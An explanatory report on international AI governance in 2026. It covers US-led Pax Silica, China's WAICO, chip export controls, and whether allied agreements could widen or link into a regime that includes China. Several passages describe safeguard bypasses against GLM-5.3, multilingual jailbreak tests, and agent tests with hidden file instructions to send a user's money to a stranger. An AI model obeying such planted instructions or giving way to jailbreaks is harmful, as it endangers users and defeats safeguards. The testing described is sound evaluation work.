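# Can AI agreements among allied states grow into a global regime that includes China?

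## The question and the states it concerns

International AI governance consists of the agreements, organisations and shared practices through which governments try to steer how states and companies build and use artificial intelligence (AI). In December 2026 it has two main centres. The United States, the European Union and their partners have made many agreements and declarations on chip supply chains, safety testing, incident reporting and human rights. China has signed few of them, and in July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Both sides signed an early declaration and sit in United Nations forums, and there is also a bilateral dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold in September 2026. But no agreement sets binding limits on frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability)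 in both the United States and China. Whether the allied agreements could help to produce one is an open question, and the answer depends on what kind of agreements they are.

The term "allied states" covers the United States, the EU and the partners that regularly join their AI agreements. These partners need not be military allies. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have no mutual-defence treaty with the United States, yet both signed the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, which opposes the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The other eight signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

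China's partners are mostly outside the allied group. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), WAICO's 29 founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed at the end of July, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) from the Beijing news site Qianlong. The two camps overlap slightly. Kazakhstan, for example, has signed both the WAICO agreement and the declaration of Pax Silica, the US-led group that coordinates AI supply chains.

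### Kinds of agreement

A bilateral agreement has two parties, but usage varies for larger groups. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) starts from the political scientist John Ruggie's definition, under which three or more states act multilaterally when they coordinate their relations by general principles "which specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions". A group of seven states could meet that definition. But Natorski also notes that scholars distinguish multilateralism from small coalitions by its inclusiveness, which is the difference that matters most for a question about global reach. "Multilateral" is therefore best kept for agreements open to all or nearly all states, and "plurilateral" for agreements among a limited group of three or more. Most allied AI agreements are plurilateral.

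A regime is broader than any single agreement and consists of the rules, institutions and shared expectations by which states govern one subject, such as civil aviation or the trade in nuclear material. Accession is the procedure by which a state joins an agreement that others have already made. Some agreements are open to any state that accepts their duties, while others require an invitation or the consent of every existing member.

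Agreements also differ in legal form, which affects what the other parties can do when a signatory breaks its word. If a state breaks a treaty that binds it, the other parties have a legal claim. They can demand that it stop the breach and make up for the damage, suspend their own duties if the breach is serious, and go to a court or an arbitrator if the states concerned have accepted one. A political declaration gives them no such claim, so a government that ignores one risks only public criticism and less trust in its next promise. A memorandum of understanding usually sets out practical cooperation between governments or agencies, such as an exchange of test results between two public laboratories. Most memoranda are not legally binding, although a few are, if their wording shows that the parties intended it. When one side stops delivering under a non-binding memorandum, the other can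 stop too, and the cooperation lapses.

A state that signs a treaty must normally ratify it before being bound, which often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty usually enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it. The recent treaty on the high seas shows how long this can take. States could sign it from 20 September 2023. According to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*, the sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025, and the treaty took effect 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. The number of states that have signed an AI treaty is therefore a poor measure of how many it binds.

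A binding agreement does not necessarily impose strong duties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, praised it as a possible model but pointed out that it lacks a robust mechanism for reporting and enforcement. A non-binding text, on the other hand, can change behaviour if governments write its content into their own laws. Whether an agreement is binding determines what remedy the other parties have, but not how much a state has promised or how likely it is to comply.

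### The main arrangements

The table lists the main arrangements in date order. The count for Pax Silica comes from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The group began with seven signatories in December 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records the EU's signature the following June. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes WAICO's founding agreement as a treaty. The evaluation network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links public testing institutes and was previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

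| Arrangement | Date | Legal form | Members | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Political declaration | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Sept 2024 | Treaty | 10 signatories on the opening day | Signed | Signed | No |
| Evaluation network | Nov 2024 | Non-binding cooperation | 10 at launch | Yes | Yes | No |
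| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Aug 2025 | General Assembly resolution | Open to all 193 UN members | As UN member | Through its member states | As UN member |
| Pax Silica | Dec 2025 | Political declaration | 25 signatories by Aug 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| WAICO | July 2026 | Treaty | 37 signatories by 1 Aug 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| US–China AI dialogue | Sept 2026 | Bilateral talks | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
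| Paris Call | Nov 2026 | Political declaration | 6 states and 10 companies | No | France signed | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | Nov 2026 | Political declaration | 10 | Yes | No | No |

The United States and China appear together in three rows of the table, none of which is a treaty. Each of the two treaties includes only one of them. Natorski observes a related imbalance across the field, where frameworks are multiplying but only a few states participate continuously in the most significant ones.

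### Why China's participation matters

Chinese developers are months behind the frontier, not the years that would let allied states govern it among themselves and leave China for later. Most of the evidence for this gap concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can download, run and alter them. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models.

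*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model, the kind anyone can download, on a common benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. By this measure, the strongest open-weight model is Chinese and leads its nearest American equivalent by about three months.

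Other measures give a wider gap, particularly in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI, in its collection *Open-weight models*, put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026, when the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its figure for general capability, published in May, was four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the previous version and found the gap narrower in cybersecurity than in overall capability. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December in overall capability and one from February in cybersecurity. The tests differ, and the disagreement is a reason to treat any single figure as rough. It is clearer that the gap is narrowing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the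 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

All these figures compare released models. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the distance to the best American systems could be larger than the figures suggest. The United States also has far more computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The allied states therefore control the frontier and can set its rules without Beijing, but only for the few months in which a new capability exists solely in American laboratories. If the pattern of the past two years holds, a comparable model then becomes available for download, and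 a limit that binds only American companies no longer prevents others from obtaining the capability.

Chinese models are also used well beyond China. In November 2026, the news site The Record reported, the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Nobody has a full count, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to tell the developer or any government.

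### Risks that cross borders

Many harms from AI stay within one country. If a public agency uses a biased system to decide welfare claims, the people harmed live under the government that can forbid the practice. But when someone misuses a powerful general-purpose model, the developer, the attacker and the victim may be in three different countries.

Cyberattacks are the best-documented case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, and has an interest in the comparison, but outside evidence also suggests that GLM's safeguards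 are weak. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Stronger safeguards at release would solve only part of the problem, since users can remove them from a model whose weights they hold.

According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, not a Chinese model, was the first able to build such attacks autonomously, some five months earlier, and the company restricted access so that defenders could repair software first. But by June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were telling organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026),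 in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read their warning as an admission that no one can now limit these capabilities to benign users.

Biological misuse has the same structure, except that a pathogen would spread across borders by itself. Loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people who run it, also has this structure, because a system with internet access could do damage far from the laboratory that built it. China and the United States have both acknowledged these dangers, at least on paper. Both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which refers to possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models and lists cybersecurity and biotechnology among the areas of concern.

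### Two meanings of "basis"

An allied agreement could form the basis of a global regime in two quite different ways, but people often treat them as one.

One way is widening, in which a group of states makes an agreement, others join, and China eventually does too, so that a single text covers everyone. China would then take on duties that other governments had drafted, or the members would have to reopen the text to bring it in. The advantage is one set of rules and one place to settle disputes over them.

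The other is linking, in which the allied and Chinese agreements remain separate, with different members and purposes, but the two sides connect them at particular points. For instance, they might report serious incidents in a common format, or accept each other's tests or certificates in place of their own, which is called mutual recognition. The result would be a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body above them. Linking requires less of each government at the start, since none has to join the other side's organisation, but it leaves gaps wherever the two sides have built no connection.

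An arrangement with no prospect of widening can still be useful for linking. A group formed to reduce its members' dependence on China is unlikely to admit China, but its members may have gained experience in tracking chips, which a later agreement between the two sides would need.

### Four tests

Whether a particular arrangement could serve in either way depends on four things.

The arrangement must be open to China. Widening requires accession rules that permit China to join and existing members who would let it. Linking requires that members be allowed to cooperate with outsiders, which some security agreements restrict.

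China must have a reason to take part. Governments usually accept limits either to obtain a club benefit, which is an advantage that members receive and outsiders can be denied, or because they fear a danger they cannot manage alone. If an agreement offers China only constraints, China probably won't join, even if the accession clause makes joining easy.

An agreement that is to include China must set duties that others can check. Such verification matters more between rivals than between friends, because neither rival will restrain itself on trust alone. A promise to "promote safe AI" is too vague to check. If a state instead promises to test every model above a stated size before release and to share the results, the other side at least knows what evidence to ask for.

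Finally, the arrangement must cover the frontier developers. A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable models, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage. WAICO has 37 signatory states, but they do not include the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover the Chinese developers Z.ai and the maker of Kimi. The US–China AI dialogue has only two members, but they have jurisdiction over nearly all the frontier developers.

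## US-led agreements on AI supply chains and technology

The US State Department calls Pax Silica its "flagship effort" to secure the AI supply chain, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica*. The agreement covers the minerals, energy, chips, cables and data centres that AI needs, but barely addresses what AI models may do. Washington also signed bilateral technology deals with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea in 2025. It determines who may buy the most advanced chips through export controls, the only one of the three instruments with legal force.

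No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Typically an American company such as Nvidia designs it, TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 China announced broad licence requirements for exporting them, then suspended most of the new rules a month later under a trade truce with the United States. Within weeks, the United States and its allies formed Pax Silica. Its aims include reducing "coercive dependencies" and protecting the materials and capabilities AI depends on, according to a State Department statement reported in The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

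### The founding declaration

The United States and six other governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired the meeting. The other signatories were Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"*). An academic at the National University of Singapore explained the choice of members in Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025): Japan and South Korea are central to advanced chip manufacturing and Australia to critical minerals, Britain contributes standards-setting and intelligence links, and Israel contributes AI and defence technology.

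The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long and its verbs are mild. The signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". They hope to work together on every layer of the technology, from minerals and energy through semiconductors to "frontier foundation models". Three passages come closest to a promise:

- The signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.
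- They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. The declaration's examples of market distortion are overcapacity and dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices.
- They "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce the rules that each country already has for protecting sensitive technology.

*Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) describes the declaration as non-binding, so a government could sign it without changing any laws.

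The declaration creates no secretariat and sets no budget, reporting duty or penalty. The State Department convenes the meetings. Helberg has presented this light structure as a strength, calling Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

The declaration also has no admission procedure. Its closest equivalent to an entry condition is an undefined reference to "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices". Existing signatories have no vote on newcomers. In practice, a government joins by signing, and the US government publicly welcomes it.

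The declaration also does not mention observers. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) as guests at the founding, but the declaration attaches no rights to guest status. Taiwan's position is the oddest, since its factories make most of the advanced chips whose supply the group wants to secure.

### Growth and money

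Qatar became the eighth signatory on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology. The UAE signed later that month. India followed in February, on the last day of the AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari (2026) notes that India had not taken part in the December meeting, and that some observers worried it had missed its chance to work with like-minded countries. The EU, previously a guest, signed on 25 June. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

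Counts of the founding group vary because some include governments that attended without signing. Elcano, for example, lists nine members, including the Netherlands and the UAE, but Fortune reported that both joined the early discussions as non-signatories. Fortune's academic source described them as part of an "outer ring".

The same academic expected further growth to depend on concrete mechanisms, such as financing, common standards or coordinated purchasing. But the group more than tripled in eight months with few of these in place. Signing required little of countries, and India's worries suggest that staying out may have looked risky.

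In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure, and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

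The most concrete project is Pax Pass, a system to speed high-value AI goods through Panama, which Helberg announced at a second summit on 25 June 2026. In August the State Department invited bids to build a cargo-verification platform there, with each award capped at $50 million. The platform would use cryptography to confirm what a shipment contains and where it has been, and AI to choose which cargo to inspect. Qualifying shipments would clear customs faster. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract or that work had begun.

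### The AI Opportunity statement

The June summit also produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. According to ITIF, 35 countries had signed it by August, ten more than had signed the founding declaration. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation that lets companies test and deploy AI at scale. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will explore exporting their "AI stack", the full set of layers from chips to applications, to partner countries. The statement also covers private industry, including cross-border venture capital, data centres and investment in both open and closed models.

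When Helberg launched the AI Opportunity statement, he said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". This matters for a global regime because limits on frontier models are restrictions. The word "safety" appears in neither the statement nor the founding declaration. Both use "trusted" and "secure" instead, mostly to describe suppliers and networks. Signing the statement does not prevent a government from regulating frontier models, and the EU has signed the founding declaration while keeping its binding AI law. But these texts contain no safety duties, so governments could not build a safety agreement by extending them.

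### The San Francisco Declaration

The third text, the San Francisco Declaration, has the narrowest membership and the most pointed content. The seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India signed it on 15 November 2026 at what the State Department called a Pax Silica Founders Retreat. Bureaucracy Times listed the same ten signatories in an article published on 3 December.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) sets out the contents. The signatories agree on a common framework for identifying two kinds of asset that need protection:

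- **Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or acquisition by "hostile actors" could bring military or intelligence advantages, create undue economic leverage or threaten security.
- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, energy networks, communications systems and digital platforms that would cause serious harm if someone disrupted them, took hostile control of them or exposed their data.

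The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective rules. It proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and security and resilience. These would be the first standing bodies under any of the three texts. Bureaucracy Times points out that the declaration leaves open how the signatories will carry out their commitments.

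| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject | Bodies it provides for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 Dec 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by Aug 2026 | Supply chains for AI | None |
| AI Opportunity statement | 25 June 2026 | 35 by Aug 2026 | Light regulation, investment, joint exports | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 Nov 2026 | 10 | Protection of technology and infrastructure | Five proposed working groups |

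Many more governments have endorsed AI investment than have endorsed protecting technology from hostile states. Part of the difference may reflect who was invited to a founders' meeting. Still, if security commitments attract only ten signatures even among Washington's partners, the group's large headline numbers are weak evidence of how many governments would join it in restricting China.

### The claim that Pax Silica isolates nobody

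When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it described the group as "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others". The three texts partly support this description, since none of them names China or calls for members to stop trading with it.

The San Francisco text is harder to reconcile with the claim. Its signatories, who call themselves "aligned partners", want to keep certain technologies from hostile actors, resist economic coercion and counter non-market practices. Washington usually complains about China in these terms. Asia Society thinks the text heavily implies that China is the source of the coercion, and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition "to compete with China" on AI supply chains. Chinese state media took the same view, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration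 Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories "an exclusive small circle". The American claim is therefore fair for ordinary trade but not for the technologies on the protected list, which the signatories intend to keep from outsiders.

### The bilateral technology deals

Three months before Pax Silica, the United States began signing Technology Prosperity Deals with individual allies. It signed the first with the United Kingdom on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. Deals with Japan and South Korea followed on 28 and 29 October. All three are non-binding memoranda that cover AI and other technologies, including quantum computing.

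Their AI provisions overlap heavily. In each, the two governments agree to promote "pro-innovation" AI policy. The Japanese and South Korean memoranda also support joint efforts to export AI systems, from hardware to applications. The British memorandum provides for shared research programmes that apply AI to science.

Unlike the Pax Silica texts, the deals also give a role to the public institutes that test AI models. CAISI, the US testing centre, is to work with its British, Japanese and South Korean counterparts on measurement and standards. The British memorandum adds staff exchanges and work to understand what the most advanced models can do. These provisions are the part of the US-led agreements most relevant to frontier safety. They provide for cooperation between the institutes and place no duty on any developer.

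The British deal soon showed how little protection a memorandum gives. Under its text, the deal would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. In mid-December 2025, within days of Britain signing the Pax Silica Declaration, news organisations reported that Washington had suspended the technology deal. American officials were unhappy with the trade talks, where disputes included Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Britain stayed in the wider group despite the dispute, signing the San Francisco Declaration eleven months later, as did Japan and South Korea.

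### How chip export controls work

Export controls are national law. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists sensitive goods and specifies the destinations and buyers for which exporters need a licence. It can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and exporters who break the rules risk fines and prison. The rules also apply to many goods made abroad with American technology, so the US government can stop a Taiwanese factory from making an advanced chip for a Chinese customer.

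The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since a revision a year later, the main measure has been "total processing performance". This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Under the 2023 rules, a data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence for China, which officials normally refused. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

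On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% cut. A Commerce Department rule put this into effect in January 2026. Officials would consider licences case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 on the processing performance measure used in US export controls and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, while Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not. For each product, a seller could ship to China at most half the volume it sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.

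Allied governments run their own export controls. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines in 2023, after long talks with Washington. The Pax Silica Declaration encourages this kind of coordination when it refers to enforcing "our respective policies", but it did not create the controls, and they would remain in force without it.

### What members receive

If Pax Silica were a true club, members would get advanced chips and outsiders would not. The Biden administration designed something close to this in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have given 18 close allies and partners nearly free access, capped sales to most other countries and kept China out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before its main provisions took effect. Pax Silica did not replace the rule, and its membership differs from the rule's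 list of close allies and partners. The rule would have capped sales to five of the ten San Francisco signatories: Singapore, Israel, India, Qatar and the UAE.

Washington has decided chip access country by country. Under the 2023 rules, an exporter could generally send Nvidia's best chips to Japan or Britain without a licence but needed one for Qatar or the UAE. The Pax Silica Declaration does not change any signatory's licensing category. In November 2025, before Pax Silica existed, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. The UAE has a separate AI Acceleration Partnership with Washington, which Helberg singled out for praise at the June summit, according to The National (2026).

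Four days before the first Pax Silica signing, Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, which had not joined any of the agreements. By the measure in the US rules, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits on sales to China.

Washington can also withhold AI from its partners. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to its Mythos model (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Users in allied countries lost public access too. The promise to "endeavor" to share the full range of AI technology gave their governments no right to object.

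Membership reliably gives signatories a place in meetings with the US government and early involvement in projects such as Pax Pass, and it may improve their chances of investment. They may also receive benefits that outsiders lack if the fund and the cargo system begin to operate. For now, the US government still decides whether to grant them the most valuable benefit, access to chips and models.

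### Pax Silica and a regime that includes China

No clause bars China from joining Pax Silica, but the group is unlikely to expand to include China because it aims to depend less on the country. To join, China would also have to endorse criticism of practices that Washington attributes to it.

Linking faces fewer formal barriers. The founding declaration does not forbid members to cooperate with outsiders, and Kazakhstan already belongs to both camps. The obstacles are national export controls, which can prevent a company or laboratory from sharing controlled technology with Chinese partners regardless of what the declarations permit. Sharing only incident reports or test results might avoid most of these obstacles, but it would still need care because details of how a model fails can reveal how it works.

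China might want what the United States controls, above all better chips. But joining Pax Silica would not bring a licence to buy them, so the incentive for China would come from looser export controls rather than from membership. That incentive may also be weakening. In August 2025 Chinese regulators urged domestic companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, partly to support Chinese chipmakers. The Pax Silica texts do not offer chip access in return for safety commitments, and whether Washington could make that trade is a separate question.

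The texts contain almost nothing that another party could check. An outsider cannot verify whether a state has "encouraged" partnership or "endeavored" to share technology. Export controls are much more precise, since officials can test a chip's performance and count shipments. The Panama system, if it works, would add a way to trace cargo that a later agreement with China could use. But China would have reason to distrust a tracking system that its rivals built partly to deny it technology, so both sides would probably need to redesign the system before either could rely on it.

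Pax Silica's members have jurisdiction over the leading American developers and much of the hardware those developers depend on. This gives the members considerable potential leverage, but the group places no duties on the developers and has no authority over Chinese ones. The US government acted on frontier models in June 2026 through its own export controls and an executive order that, according to Lau and colleagues, called on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review.

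## Allied commitments on safety testing and incident reporting

Allied governments have mostly dealt with AI safety outside their supply-chain agreements. Their main efforts are the G7's Hiroshima Process, the evaluation network, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. All four rely on voluntary promises, and China takes part in none of them. But they were not created to reduce dependence on China, and they contain no complaints about Chinese trade practices. That makes them a more plausible starting point than Pax Silica for a wider regime.

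### The Hiroshima code of conduct

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States, launched the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's chairmanship. The group agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, about half of which directly concern frontier safety.

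Under the code, developers should test a model at several points, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The tests should check whether the model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hack computer systems, copy itself or train other models. Developers should publish a report on each significant new release, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should also share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, and protect their model weights from theft. The remaining actions cover topics such as watermarking, technical standards and personal data.

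All of this is guidance for companies. The G7 governments "call on" developers to follow it while they work on more lasting rules, and each government may apply it in its own way. The governments' own main promise was to develop proposals, with the OECD and others, for monitoring developers. The code sets no capability level at which a developer must stop, and no deadline for reporting an incident.

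### What developers report to the OECD

The resulting monitoring tool is a public questionnaire, which the OECD launched in February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes it as a set of structured questions built around the code's eleven actions. Answers cover seven areas: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incident management, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and wider human interests. Organisations describe their general practices, so a reader may learn that a company runs red-team exercises but not how a particular model performed in them.

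The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* summarises the first 19 reports. Every organisation described several layers of protection, such as secure testing environments and real-time monitoring. They differed more in what they made public. Companies that sell to consumers often published detailed documents about their models, while companies that sell to other businesses often shared this information only with their clients. Some organisations asked for drop-down menus and clearer guidance, which suggests that free-form answers had been hard to write and would be hard to compare.

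Version 2.0 followed in May 2026. It has a simpler form and separate questions for model developers and for companies that only use models, and it covers AI agents. The OECD (2026) says more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 35 of them since the start of October. Of those 35, French organisations filed ten, Japanese organisations eight and American organisations seven. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each filed twice, and the OECD (2025) lists Google among those that filed in the first round. The French developer Mistral AI pledged in May to file a report but had not done so by mid-November.

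No Chinese organisation has filed a report. The total is also a poor measure of how many frontier AI developers take part, because the filers include the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD publishes submissions in full without reviewing or verifying them, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

Governments outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima AI Process through its Friends Group, founded in May 2024. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) lists 57 countries and the EU as members in October 2025. The United States, India, Kenya and the UAE belonged, but China did not. At least three members, Serbia, Brunei and Vietnam, signed WAICO's founding agreement in 2026, so they evidently saw no conflict in joining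 both.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group had grown to 66 members by its Tokyo meeting in March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Brazil, a founding member of WAICO, attended as an observer. Members have few obligations, because the group works on its yearly action plan "on a voluntary basis".

### The evaluation network

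The evaluation network's members can test models themselves, whereas questionnaires depend on what companies choose to disclose. The network links public institutes and offices in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 under its original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their mission statement set out intentions to advance research on the risks of advanced AI and to work towards common methods of testing.

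The members dropped "safety" from the network's name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the coordinator at the same time. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The two leading members, Britain and the United States, had already renamed their own institutes that year. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security", and the American one, now CAISI, dropped the word. Since then, the network has focused on measurement, with less emphasis on what governments should do about the results.

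The United States has remained a member of the network. Its standards agency, NIST (2026), says openly that CAISI, the NIST center that hosted the San Diego meeting, will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. China would therefore have reason to ask whether the network would treat Chinese models evenly.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice. The guide advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, recording results and keeping test settings and scoring comparable. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Without elicitation, a test can make a dangerous model look harmless. A companion article from Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose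 their aims and methods but withhold material that could help an attacker, such as test questions on biological weapons.

### How the joint tests worked

The network has published three joint tests. For the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text.

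The second test checked whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Singapore's institute led the work and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The members translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third model then judged each answer, and human annotators checked its judgements.

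Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though both models stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Mandarin, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The automated judge was useful as a first pass but unreliable on subtle cases. The results are limited because most languages had few annotators and the published figures come from a single run per language.

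The third test, in 2025, concerned AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The Singapore strand used about 160 tasks, which the members translated from English into eight other languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the harmless work and ignored the hidden instruction, and failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the whole task.

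The second test prompted the members to use two automated judges this time instead of one. Seah and colleagues prioritized improving the method over ranking models. The exercises were therefore more useful as practice than as safety checks. The members learned how to get comparable results in different countries, but no developer had to delay or change a model because of the exercises.

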